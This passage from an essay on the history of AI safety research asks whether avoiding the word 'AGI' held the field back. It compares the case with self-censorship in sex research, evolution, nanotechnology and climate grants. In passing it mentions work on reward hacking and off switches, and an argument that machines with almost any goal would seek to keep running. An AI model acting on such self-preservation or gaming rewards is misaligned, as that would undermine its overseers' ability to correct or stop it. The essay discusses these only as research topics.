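These rewards would have discouraged long-term safety work along with all other research that did not raise a score, so they can't explain why people mocked this subject in particular. They were also still in place in 2025, after safety papers had multiplied. Incentives could therefore explain both the neglect and the recovery only if the field had begun to reward safety work. That may well have happened once researchers could measure how often a language model misbehaved.

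Some researchers thought the harm AI was already doing mattered more than long-term risk, an objection Yampolskiy also lists. But few people were studying harm from AI systems in use in the 1990s and early 2000s, so that work can hardly have drawn many researchers away from long-term safety. The objection better explains the neglect after about 2015. Even then, attention to present harm may also have helped people take long-term risk seriously. Alexander thought that Russell's book avoided sounding weird partly because the media had already convinced readers that AI was causing problems.

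### Avoiding a word or disputing an idea?

In September 2016, the month of Etzioni's article, a panel of prominent researchers published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). It was the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes as a periodic assessment of AI meant to last a century. The 2016 report covered eight areas in which AI was starting to affect city life. Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks helped write it.

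AI100's *Overview* reproduces the opening paragraph, which says that the frightening machines of films and novels are fictional and that there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

Russell was astonished, and wrote in his 2019 article that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He noted that the panel gave no arguments for the claim, and suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against what looked like an attack.

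Russell may have read too much into the sentence. A "race of superhuman robots" suggests a population of walking machines, as in the films the panel had just mentioned, and someone could doubt that such machines will exist while expecting software to outdo people at most mental work. But a quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's anonymous survey had said that we would never achieve superintelligence, so some senior researchers did hold the view Russell found surprising.

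Either way, the panel raised the idea of superhuman machines in its first paragraph in order to reject it. It described the idea only in its most cinematic form, so a student reading the report would have learned that such machines belonged in films. Gieryn's term "boundary-work" fits this fairly well, because the panel was separating science from fiction and could do that without banning a word.

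Russell grouped such reactions under "various forms of denial". He had heard well-known researchers argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, or that no machine has ever killed millions of people and so none will. The most common reply was that we could always switch the machine off. Andrew Ng compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered, much as Omohundro did, that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

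Russell was promoting a book and chose some of these arguments because they were bad. "Denial" is also a claim about motives, which he couldn't observe. His examples do show prominent people discussing superintelligent machines in public and saying why they weren't worried. Nobody on his list refused to discuss the subject. The closest to an objection about language came from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that by this standard humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, which have better short-term memory for some tasks.

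Yampolskiy's much longer list of 35 objections to concern about AI risk points the same way. Most are claims about machines, forecasts or priorities, and only one, "Keep it Quiet", is plainly about what people should say aloud. As an example of that attitude, he reports that some senior researchers worried that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI would affect the funding of AI research, and contacted its writers. They objected to publicity for the danger, so a more tactful vocabulary would not have reassured them much. But a list of published arguments would miss the reasons people kept to themselves, and few would admit in print that they were afraid of sounding foolish.

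The record from 2016 to 2019 therefore shows mostly open dispute, at least among senior people. Etzioni, for example, repeatedly said that he thought the danger was remote. He had called for safety research in 1994, and the AAAI circulated his question with the word "Superintelligence" in it. He later published a list of warning signs that AGI was near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that formulate their own learning problems among them.

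Open dispute among senior researchers can still silence junior ones. A PhD student who read that a fellow of the AAAI had likened Bostrom to Trump had reason to avoid the topic even if nobody forbade it. But the student would have been responding to a public fight over whether the danger was real, and the taboo word mattered mainly as a sign of which side someone was on.

### The case for avoiding "AGI"

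Some researchers think the field was right to be wary of the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the fullest case in a paper at ICML in 2025, when AGI had become an ordinary business goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People use one term for different goals and think they agree |
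| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Political or ethical choices pass for technical ones |
| Goal Lottery | Luck and incentives select a goal that has little merit |
| Generality Debt | "It will be general" becomes an excuse to postpone hard decisions |
| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say |

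OpenAI's definitions of AGI illustrate the first trap. Its public definition, from 2018, describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports cited by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a different test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could pass either test and fail the other. If two partner companies can use the word so differently, a referee has some reason to ask what a paper means by it.

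Altmeyer and colleagues concentrated on bad science, and they tested their complaint with an experiment. In 2023 a widely shared paper had reported that language models contain maps of the world. Its evidence came from a "linear probe", a simple statistical model that tries to predict something, here a place's coordinates, from the numbers inside a network. Altmeyer and colleagues took places in ten countries and blurred their coordinates by mixing them half and half with random noise:

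$$\text{input} = 0.5 \times \text{coordinate} + 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

They added many random features and fed everything into a small, untrained neural network. A probe still recovered a rough map, even though the network could not have learned any geography. They concluded that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI.

The experiment supports caution about big claims, but it doesn't show that language models lack an internal picture of the world. The untrained network received a damaged version of the coordinates as its input. A language model receives text, which probably includes some coordinates, but extracting and organising them is harder. Altmeyer and colleagues admitted that their map was far from perfect.

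Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and include more people in choosing them. They also consider the alternative of keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. One existing proposal would grade progress in levels, as the car industry grades self-driving. They can't rule out that such efforts will work, but they think the term is now so hyped that careful definitions won't fix the problem.

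None of this is a reason to avoid studying the risk. Without using "AGI" or "superintelligence", Dafoe and Russell warned of an unpredictable and possibly irreversible "optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". Research on reward hacking and off switches did not need the terms either. A demand for specific goals might even help safety researchers, since "will this system let us correct it?" is a better question than "is AGI safe?"

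The norm that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues defend also differs from a taboo, because an author can supply a definition when a referee asks for one. Their argument fits 2025 better than 2005, when few companies were selling AGI and there was little hype about it. They cite the long neglect of deep learning, which they attribute partly to gatekeeping, as a mistake that the field could repeat, so a community can be wrong when it discourages a goal that seems to lack merit.

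### Which change came first?

If the word was the main barrier, safety work should have risen only after researchers could say "AGI" without embarrassment. The main events came in this order:

| Date | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition | Capability |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Arguments and vocabulary |
| January–July 2015 | Open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, then the first large private grant round | Money and safety work |
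| December 2015 | Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI | Money and ambition |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the off-switch paper | Safety work |
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces the language model GPT-3 | Capability |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability and public attention |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign the statement on extinction | Vocabulary |

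Judging by Legg's and Sutskever's accounts, the term "AGI" became acceptable around 2020 or later, though not on any single date. That was years after the grants and papers of 2015 and 2016.

Safety work had also become fairly respectable before ChatGPT. In 2021, Yampolskiy cited research centres at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, and open letters with thousands of signatures. Alexander had already treated Russell's book as proof that top scientists considered AI safety worth writing about.

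So the word did not have to become acceptable before safety research could begin. Some of the early work probably got through because it used other words, such as "robust and beneficial". But other words, such as "human-level AI", had been available for at least a decade without leading to much safety research, so something besides vocabulary must have changed by 2015. One likely trigger was Bostrom's book, which itself had "superintelligence" in its title, although Bostrom, as a philosopher at Oxford, did not need the approval of machine learning reviewers.

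The early rise was small. In Silva's count of conference papers, safety's share grew by these yearly factors from 2020 to 2023 and from 2023 to 2024:

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{0.5}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.4 \qquad\qquad \frac{4.0}{1.5} \approx 2.7$$

The share was already growing by about 40% a year before it jumped in 2024. The jump came after the release of ChatGPT, a large increase in investment and the extinction statement. ChatGPT and the statement were about six months apart, and a paper usually takes longer than that to write and publish, so we can't tell from yearly counts which of them mattered more.

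Better AI systems may have made the term AGI respectable and safety research possible at about the same time. In that case, talk of AGI and work on safety would have risen together even if neither affected the other. The AI100 reports fit this pattern. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the main conclusions of the third report, published ten years after the one with the sentence about superhuman robots. They include that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be. None of the twelve conclusions mentions AGI or superintelligence. A different panel wrote the third report, but the most obvious change between the two reports is in what AI systems could do.

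Vocabulary may also have affected capability. Legg, Sutskever and their co-founders were willing to talk about AGI when most researchers weren't, and the ambition helped them attract money and staff. Their companies then built many of the systems that made the word respectable. If so, improvements in AI weren't an independent cause of the change in vocabulary, because people who ignored the taboo helped produce them.

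It would help to find periods in which one factor changed and the others didn't, since more dates from the same few years would not separate the explanations. From 2012 to 2014, AI capabilities rose quickly with little new money for safety and no change in vocabulary, and Krueger found that his fellow students in Montreal had hardly thought about the risk. This suggests that better AI alone was not enough to draw attention to the risk, at least within two years. The 2015 grant round doesn't help separate the explanations, because money, signatures and language all changed together.

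The clearest case of a word becoming less acceptable while models improved is from 2025. "Safety" became an awkward word in Washington that year, yet safety's share of conference papers rose by more than half. Researchers had begun many of those papers before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, though, and the White House has no authority over conference reviewers.

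## What happened in other sciences where a word decided what was respectable?

In machine learning, money, arguments and vocabulary all changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the vocabulary mattered. Other sciences have had episodes in which a word suddenly became risky to use while the research problem stayed the same. The episode in American health research is the most informative because a sociologist asked the people affected whether they had changed their wording or their work.

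### Sex research after 2003

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Four of the five paid for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned the NIH's director about ten grants, and the next day a committee employee sent over the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most concerned sexual behaviour, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

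The researchers had therefore had a fright but lost no money. Joanna Kempner, who had already interviewed scientists in other fields about work they would not do, studied their reactions in *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008). She interviewed 30 of them and then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come up in Congress or on the list. Eighty-two replied, a response rate of 51%. They reported these changes:

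| Reaction | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew one | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed career or moved abroad | 4 people |

The researchers removed words including "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "sex workers". One told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". NIH officials often recommended such changes, and most of the researchers thought they were cosmetic.

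Three times as many people removed words as dropped a study. The two groups may overlap, and Kempner doesn't say by how much. If everyone who dropped a study had also removed words, a third of the people who removed words lost some work. If the groups were entirely separate, a quarter of the people in either group did:

$$\frac{17}{51} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad \frac{17}{51 + 17} = 0.25$$

Most people who reacted therefore kept the work and changed its description. The share of research lost was probably smaller still, since someone who drops one study usually has others. (Kempner's abstract says that a quarter eliminated whole topics, but this seems to include the 7% who reframed their studies.)

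The difference between renaming a project and losing it was not always clear. One researcher switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health among married heterosexual couples. That counts as reframing, but it left the original question unanswered. Another researcher said that following an official's advice about language could amount to "doing a different project".

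The researchers were fairly confident that careful wording worked. About 55% agreed that the political climate had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought the controversy had reduced their own chances. All but eight had applied to the NIH again. About one in ten said they had felt proud to be on the list. Even people who felt more committed to their research censored some of their language.

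Kempner does not claim to have proved that the controversy caused these changes. Respondents were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and they may not have been typical. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to speak out. The sample included only researchers who had already won NIH grants, so it missed students who chose another subject. Nobody could check the answers against the NIH's grants database, because the researchers had removed the words a search would have looked for.

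### "Evolution" in medical journals

A word can also be rare in a field where no one has been punished for using it. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the drug kills the most vulnerable bacteria and leaves the hardier ones to multiply, so resistance spreads by evolution. The evolutionary biologist Janis Antonovics and eleven colleagues suspected that medical researchers avoided describing this as evolution.

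Antonovics, Abbate and colleagues (*Evolution by Any Other Name*, 2007) compared 15 papers on resistance from evolution and genetics journals with 15 from medical journals. They read each paper in full and marked every phrase that referred to the evolutionary process. In the evolution and genetics journals, 65.8% of the 632 phrases used the word "evolution" or a related form. In the medical journals, only 2.7% of the 292 phrases did, and ten of the 15 papers never used it. Medical researchers wrote that resistance was "emerging", "spreading" or "increasing" 60% of the time, compared with 7.5% in the evolution and genetics journals.

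The substitution did not seem to harm the science. Antonovics and colleagues thought the medical papers generally described evolution competently, with a few lapses such as saying that bacteria "had learned to resist antibiotics". They found no sign that anyone was deliberately denying evolution, and attributed the wording mostly to habit. Some medical researchers may also have thought "evolution" too vague and "emergence" more exact. *Antibiotic resistance in the wild*, a later article, likewise suggests that fields may simply have different traditions.

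Antonovics and colleagues had repeatedly heard that the NIH and NSF discouraged the word "evolution" in the titles and abstracts of proposals, to avoid controversy. One researcher told them of applicants who were pressured to replace "the evolution of sex" with "the advantage of bi-parental genomic recombination". These accounts are hearsay, and they do not fit well with the trend. Between 1991 and 2005 the word became more common in biology, with the fastest relative growth in medical and general science journals.

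Antonovics and colleagues compared research papers with news articles about them and found that journalists used "evolution" more often when the scientists had. They concluded that when scientists avoided the word, the public missed a chance to see evolution as something that affects their own health. The correlation doesn't prove that scientists' wording caused the journalists' wording, because both groups are more likely to use the word when a paper is mainly about evolution. But the word was also uncommon in the press. *How Often Are Antibiotic-Resistant Bacteria Said to "Evolve" in the News?* (Singh, Sit and colleagues, 2016) examined 1,639 newspaper articles, of which 18% used "evolve", according to *A systematic review of differential rate of use of the word "evolve"*.

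None of this shows that any research was lost. Most publications on the evolution of resistance were in medical journals, so someone who searched for the word would have missed the field where most of the work was done.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology resembles AGI more closely than the other cases because its vocabulary also referred to both an ambitious goal and a possible catastrophe. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

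Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but chemists and materials scientists began using it for almost any work on very small structures. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that began in 2000, mostly funded their kind of research. Drexler's version of the idea didn't become respectable along with the word, and his supporters started to say "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish it. Similarly, Goertzel's circle needed the term "AGI" because most work called "AI" was no longer about general intelligence.

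Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University and one of nanotechnology's best-known advocates. In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He reasoned that a machine's fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too thick to work in such a small space and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that his proposals had never involved such fingers, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded.

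That December, Chemical & Engineering News printed an exchange between the two men, introduced by its deputy editor, Rudy Baum. In Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but argued that enzymes work in water and so could not make many useful materials. Drexler answered that he meant something more like a factory, with tiny conveyors and positioning devices and no water. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would not give enough control over how they reacted, and ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

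Both sides claimed to have won the argument. The Foresight Institute treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a major concession, and its *Nobel Winner Smalley Responds to Drexler's Challenge* said he had failed to defend national nanotechnology policy. The New Atlantis (2004) wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas rigorously. But people who propose an unbuilt machine usually have to show that it can work, and Drexler had done calculations but had not built an assembler.

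Both scientists and industry kept Drexler's programme at a distance. Mark Modzelewski, a lobbyist for nanotechnology companies, called Drexler's ideas "fantasies". The New Atlantis described this as ironic, because politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not stain-free trousers. Talk of grey goo could also have frightened away the public support that the respectable version of the field depended on, which gave its leaders a reason besides the chemistry to dislike the idea.

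People could still discuss the subject, though. Drexler's open letter on the Foresight Institute's website lists his articles in several established journals, including one with "molecular manufacturing" in its title that the Royal Society published in 1995. The American nanotechnology act of December 2003 called for a study of responsible development that would cover self-replicating machines. Drexler and Chris Phoenix addressed the risk from such machines in a 2004 paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves and that deliberate misuse was a greater worry than an accident.

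Research on the danger therefore continued, but there was little of it, and most came from people who already believed assemblers were possible. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who avoided it or recorded their reasons. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), the technology writer Ray Kurzweil complained that Smalley's position denied both the promise and the peril of assemblers. If they were impossible, there was no need to fund them or to guard against them.

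Whether the technical objections justified this depends on how strong they were. In its 2006 review of the federal programme, the National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would eventually be able to do, and it favoured research tied to experiments. That uncertainty is a good reason not to spend billions on building assemblers, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger, since a small study of a possible catastrophe can be worthwhile even if the catastrophe is unlikely. However, studying an unknown machine may reveal little, a difficulty AI safety researchers also faced before capable systems existed.

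So far, the evidence favours the sceptics. Kurzweil expected molecular assembly to help overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, and that has not happened. Lack of funding may have caused the delay, but we have no way to test this. If Smalley was right, the exclusion did little harm. The comparison with AGI therefore shows how a field can dismiss a goal and its dangers together, but not that doing so is usually wrong.

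### "Climate change" in grant summaries

In 2017, Donald Trump's first year as president, fewer NSF grants mentioned "climate change" in their public summaries. WBUR, a Boston radio station, put the fall at 40%. NPR's *Climate Scientists Watch Their Words, Hoping To Stave Off Funding Cuts* (2017) reported that "extreme weather" and "environmental change" had become slightly more common, which suggests that some researchers had relabelled their work.

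Four climate researchers told NPR that they had removed the phrase "climate change" from proposals or summaries, or had advised students who did. Some scientists said NSF officials encouraged them to leave it out of a project's public description after the project had won a grant. Researchers who avoided the phrase had still seen no direct political interference in funding decisions. The climate scientist Michael Dietze thought NSF staff were trying to protect researchers, and he did not consider their advice harmful censorship.

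Relabelling does not explain the whole fall. NPR also reported that NSF had issued fewer requests for proposals on climate change, so there may have been less work to describe. Philip Mote, who directed a climate research institute in Oregon, said that some people had left climate research altogether, though he didn't give numbers.

Some researchers kept the new labels after the politics changed. Austin Becker, who studies how ports can withstand storms and floods, changed "climate" to "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term. He told Grist, a climate news organisation, that his group had "just stuck with that ever since".

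The fall in Trump's second term was much steeper. Grist counted 889 NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in 2023 and only 148 in 2025. This is a drop of 83%, although Grist gives it as 77%. NSF was also making fewer grants of every kind. According to AAU, an association of research universities, it made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, compared with an average of about 11,380 in the previous four years. We can roughly correct for this by comparing the shares:

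$$\frac{148 / 8{,}650}{889 / 11{,}380} \approx 0.22$$

The share of grants that mentioned the phrase fell by about 78%, so the general cuts explain only a small part of the drop. The calculation mixes calendar and fiscal years, but correcting this probably wouldn't change the conclusion. "Extreme weather" became more common again. Grist thinks NSF was both approving fewer climate projects and receiving proposals that avoided the phrase, but its counts don't show how much each contributed.

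Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, had seen grant proposals get through "with no problem" when they obviously studied the effects of climate change but didn't mention it by name. He had resisted changing his own wording, but gave in because losing a grant could leave a student or an employee without pay. In late 2024, his team told NSF in a grant application that they would talk to a diverse group of farmers, which was the kind of language NSF wanted at the time. Four months later, NSF asked them to promise to talk to "all American farmers" instead, and approved the grant.

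An anonymous scientist at the Department of Agriculture told Grist that a project on growing plants without soil lost its funding because the department had labeled it climate research. The project had little to do with the climate, but the department had chosen the label to please the previous administration.

### The flagged terms of 2025

Ford's trouble with "diverse" was part of a wider campaign against language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NPR (2025) reported in February that NSF was searching tens of thousands of grants for hundreds of terms. The New York Times (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz had listed 3,483 "questionable projects" at NSF. Scientific American's *Trump Takes a 'Giant Wrecking Ball' to U.S. Research* says these fell into categories such as gender, race and environmental justice.

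Being on that list was neither necessary nor sufficient for losing a grant. In a *Tidy Tuesday* data blog post, seanthimons (2025) counted 1,041 NSF grants that the government terminated in April 2025. Of these, 469 (45%) were on Cruz's list, so about 13% of the listed projects had lost their grants by then.

The number of NSF grants cancelled or suspended had grown to 1,996 by January 2026, according to a count cited in *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026). Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminations, reported in its *NSF grant data update* (2026) that $762 million remained in NSF grants that were still terminated in June. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, 2026) counted 2,291 active NIH grants terminated in early 2025, worth $2.45 billion. Courts later ordered some of the terminated grants restored.

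Many more projects survived with different wording. A study in The BMJ compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of 1,967 NIH grant abstracts. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* reports that words related to diversity disappeared at ten times the rate of other words.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether the work changed too. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff that if a project used DEI language but did not support DEI activities, they should ask for a new version without that language. Xie and colleagues found 5,461 continuing projects whose 2024 summaries contained at least one term from a later NIH screening list. A year later, 39.7% of these projects had summaries with none of the terms. Over the previous year, only 0.08% of such projects had lost all their terms.

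The edits often went beyond vocabulary. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. In 49, the new version had changed an aim, outcome or other stated part of the research that concerned the group. In 20, only the wording had changed. Reviewers disagreed fairly often before they settled on these figures, and a changed summary does not prove that the scientists changed their research. For some projects, clinical trials that still named the group remained active, but there was little evidence of this kind.

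The renamed projects kept their money, but most dropped out of the official statistics for their subject. The NIH uses software to sort its grants into subjects, such as minority health, based on their summaries. Of 281 continuing minority health projects whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, only 44 (15.7%) stayed in the category, compared with 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries. Xie and colleagues call the missing projects "uncounted science". A reader of the published totals would mistake part of the drop in those totals for a change in what the NIH was funding.

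Renaming gave much less protection when officials objected to the subject. The government terminated 46.7% of awards that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 4.8% of all awards, although it may since have reinstated many of them. After adjusting for the number of flagged terms in each award and other factors, Xie and colleagues still found a difference of 37.8 percentage points. For awards that named Black populations, the same adjustment left almost no difference. This suggests that officials were reacting to the group under study as well as to the vocabulary.

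Later NIH guidance made this distinction explicit, telling staff that they were "not just 'changing words'". NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* reports that staff could renegotiate some grants, for example by replacing "health equity" with the study of a particular health disparity. But renegotiation might be impossible if the "entire premise" of a grant depended on terms the administration rejected.

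Other changes were trivial. An NIH employee told Government Executive, in *'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'* (2026), that a researcher might have to change "diverse perspectives" to "various perspectives" or have an official justify the original. Staff didn't have the list of flagged terms, so some compiled their own from words that had caused trouble before.

Rohner and colleagues looked for effects on writing that the government did not control. They collected 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026 and used a language model to check whether flagged words referred to gender, race or the environment. They compared papers from American universities that depended heavily on federal money with papers from less dependent ones. After the lists appeared, the share of papers using flagged words this way fell by about 2.5 percentage points at the more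 dependent universities, relative to the others. This is a fairly large change, since only about 11% of all the papers used such words.

The fall also appeared among papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests self-censorship. About half of the fall came from papers mainly about gender, race or the environment, so some economists may have turned to other questions. But in work on the environment, they seem to have kept the topic and dropped the flagged words. These estimates are imprecise. When Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

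They found no clear difference in self-censorship between junior and senior economists. Kempner had found none among her health researchers either, though her sample was small. Neither study supports the suggestion, made in several accounts of AI, that people without tenure censor themselves most.

### What the cases predict for AI

If researchers who avoided the term "AGI" had behaved like Kempner's health researchers, most would have continued their work under another name. Of 30 such researchers, 20 to 23 would have kept all their projects, and the rest would have dropped at least one.

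The losses in AI could have been higher. The researchers Kempner studied had a lot to lose by changing subject, because they already had grants, data, staff and methods that their colleagues respected. In 2005, hardly anyone in AI had an established research programme on controlling highly capable machines, and a student considering the topic could have dropped it without rewriting any proposals. But public condemnation in Congress is far more frightening than eye-rolling at a conference, so the milder penalty in AI may have deterred fewer people.

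A search for "AGI" or "AI safety" in old abstracts would miss relabelled work, much as a search for "evolution" would miss many medical papers on resistance. Someone counting those words could also mistake a habit for a taboo, since a field may prefer its own words for reasons unrelated to respectability.

New wording may also have changed the work itself. The revised NIH summaries often described different aims, much as "safe interruptibility" was a narrower problem than "corrigibility". The NIH researchers knew what they had removed and could put it back later, but a student who had learned only the narrower AI problem would not know what was missing.

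A better name helps least when people reject the idea itself. Calling the technology "molecular manufacturing" did not persuade scientists who thought assemblers were impossible. Neural network researchers had more success with the name "deep learning", but only after their method had started to beat its rivals. If most machine learning researchers thought AGI was impossible or very distant, changing the vocabulary would have made only a modest difference.

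AI differed most from sex research and climate science in who enforced the norm. In those fields, politicians applied the pressure from outside, and many colleagues and grant officials sympathised with the researchers and helped them disguise their work. A euphemism only had to get past a keyword search or a hostile congressional employee. The scientist who wrote "women at risk" could still tell everyone in the department what the study was about. In AI, the disapproval came from colleagues, reviewers and supervisors. They understood the subject well enough to recognise superintelligence under another name, so relabelling would have offered less protection.

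A good argument or experiment can also change peers' minds, while politicians enforcing a list of words have little reason to change theirs. But a norm among peers has no start date, and no court or election can end it. It can also affect for decades whom a department trains and hires, whereas Kempner surveyed people only about three years after the controversy.

Surveys can measure norms among peers, however. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* surveyed about 400 professors on how reluctant they were to share their views on controversial conclusions, such as those about sex differences, and how much they wanted to discourage research on them. More conservative professors censored themselves more, as did men. Women were generally more inclined than men to discourage the research. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2005 could have shown who was keeping quiet about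 superintelligence and who wanted them to, but nobody seems to have done one.
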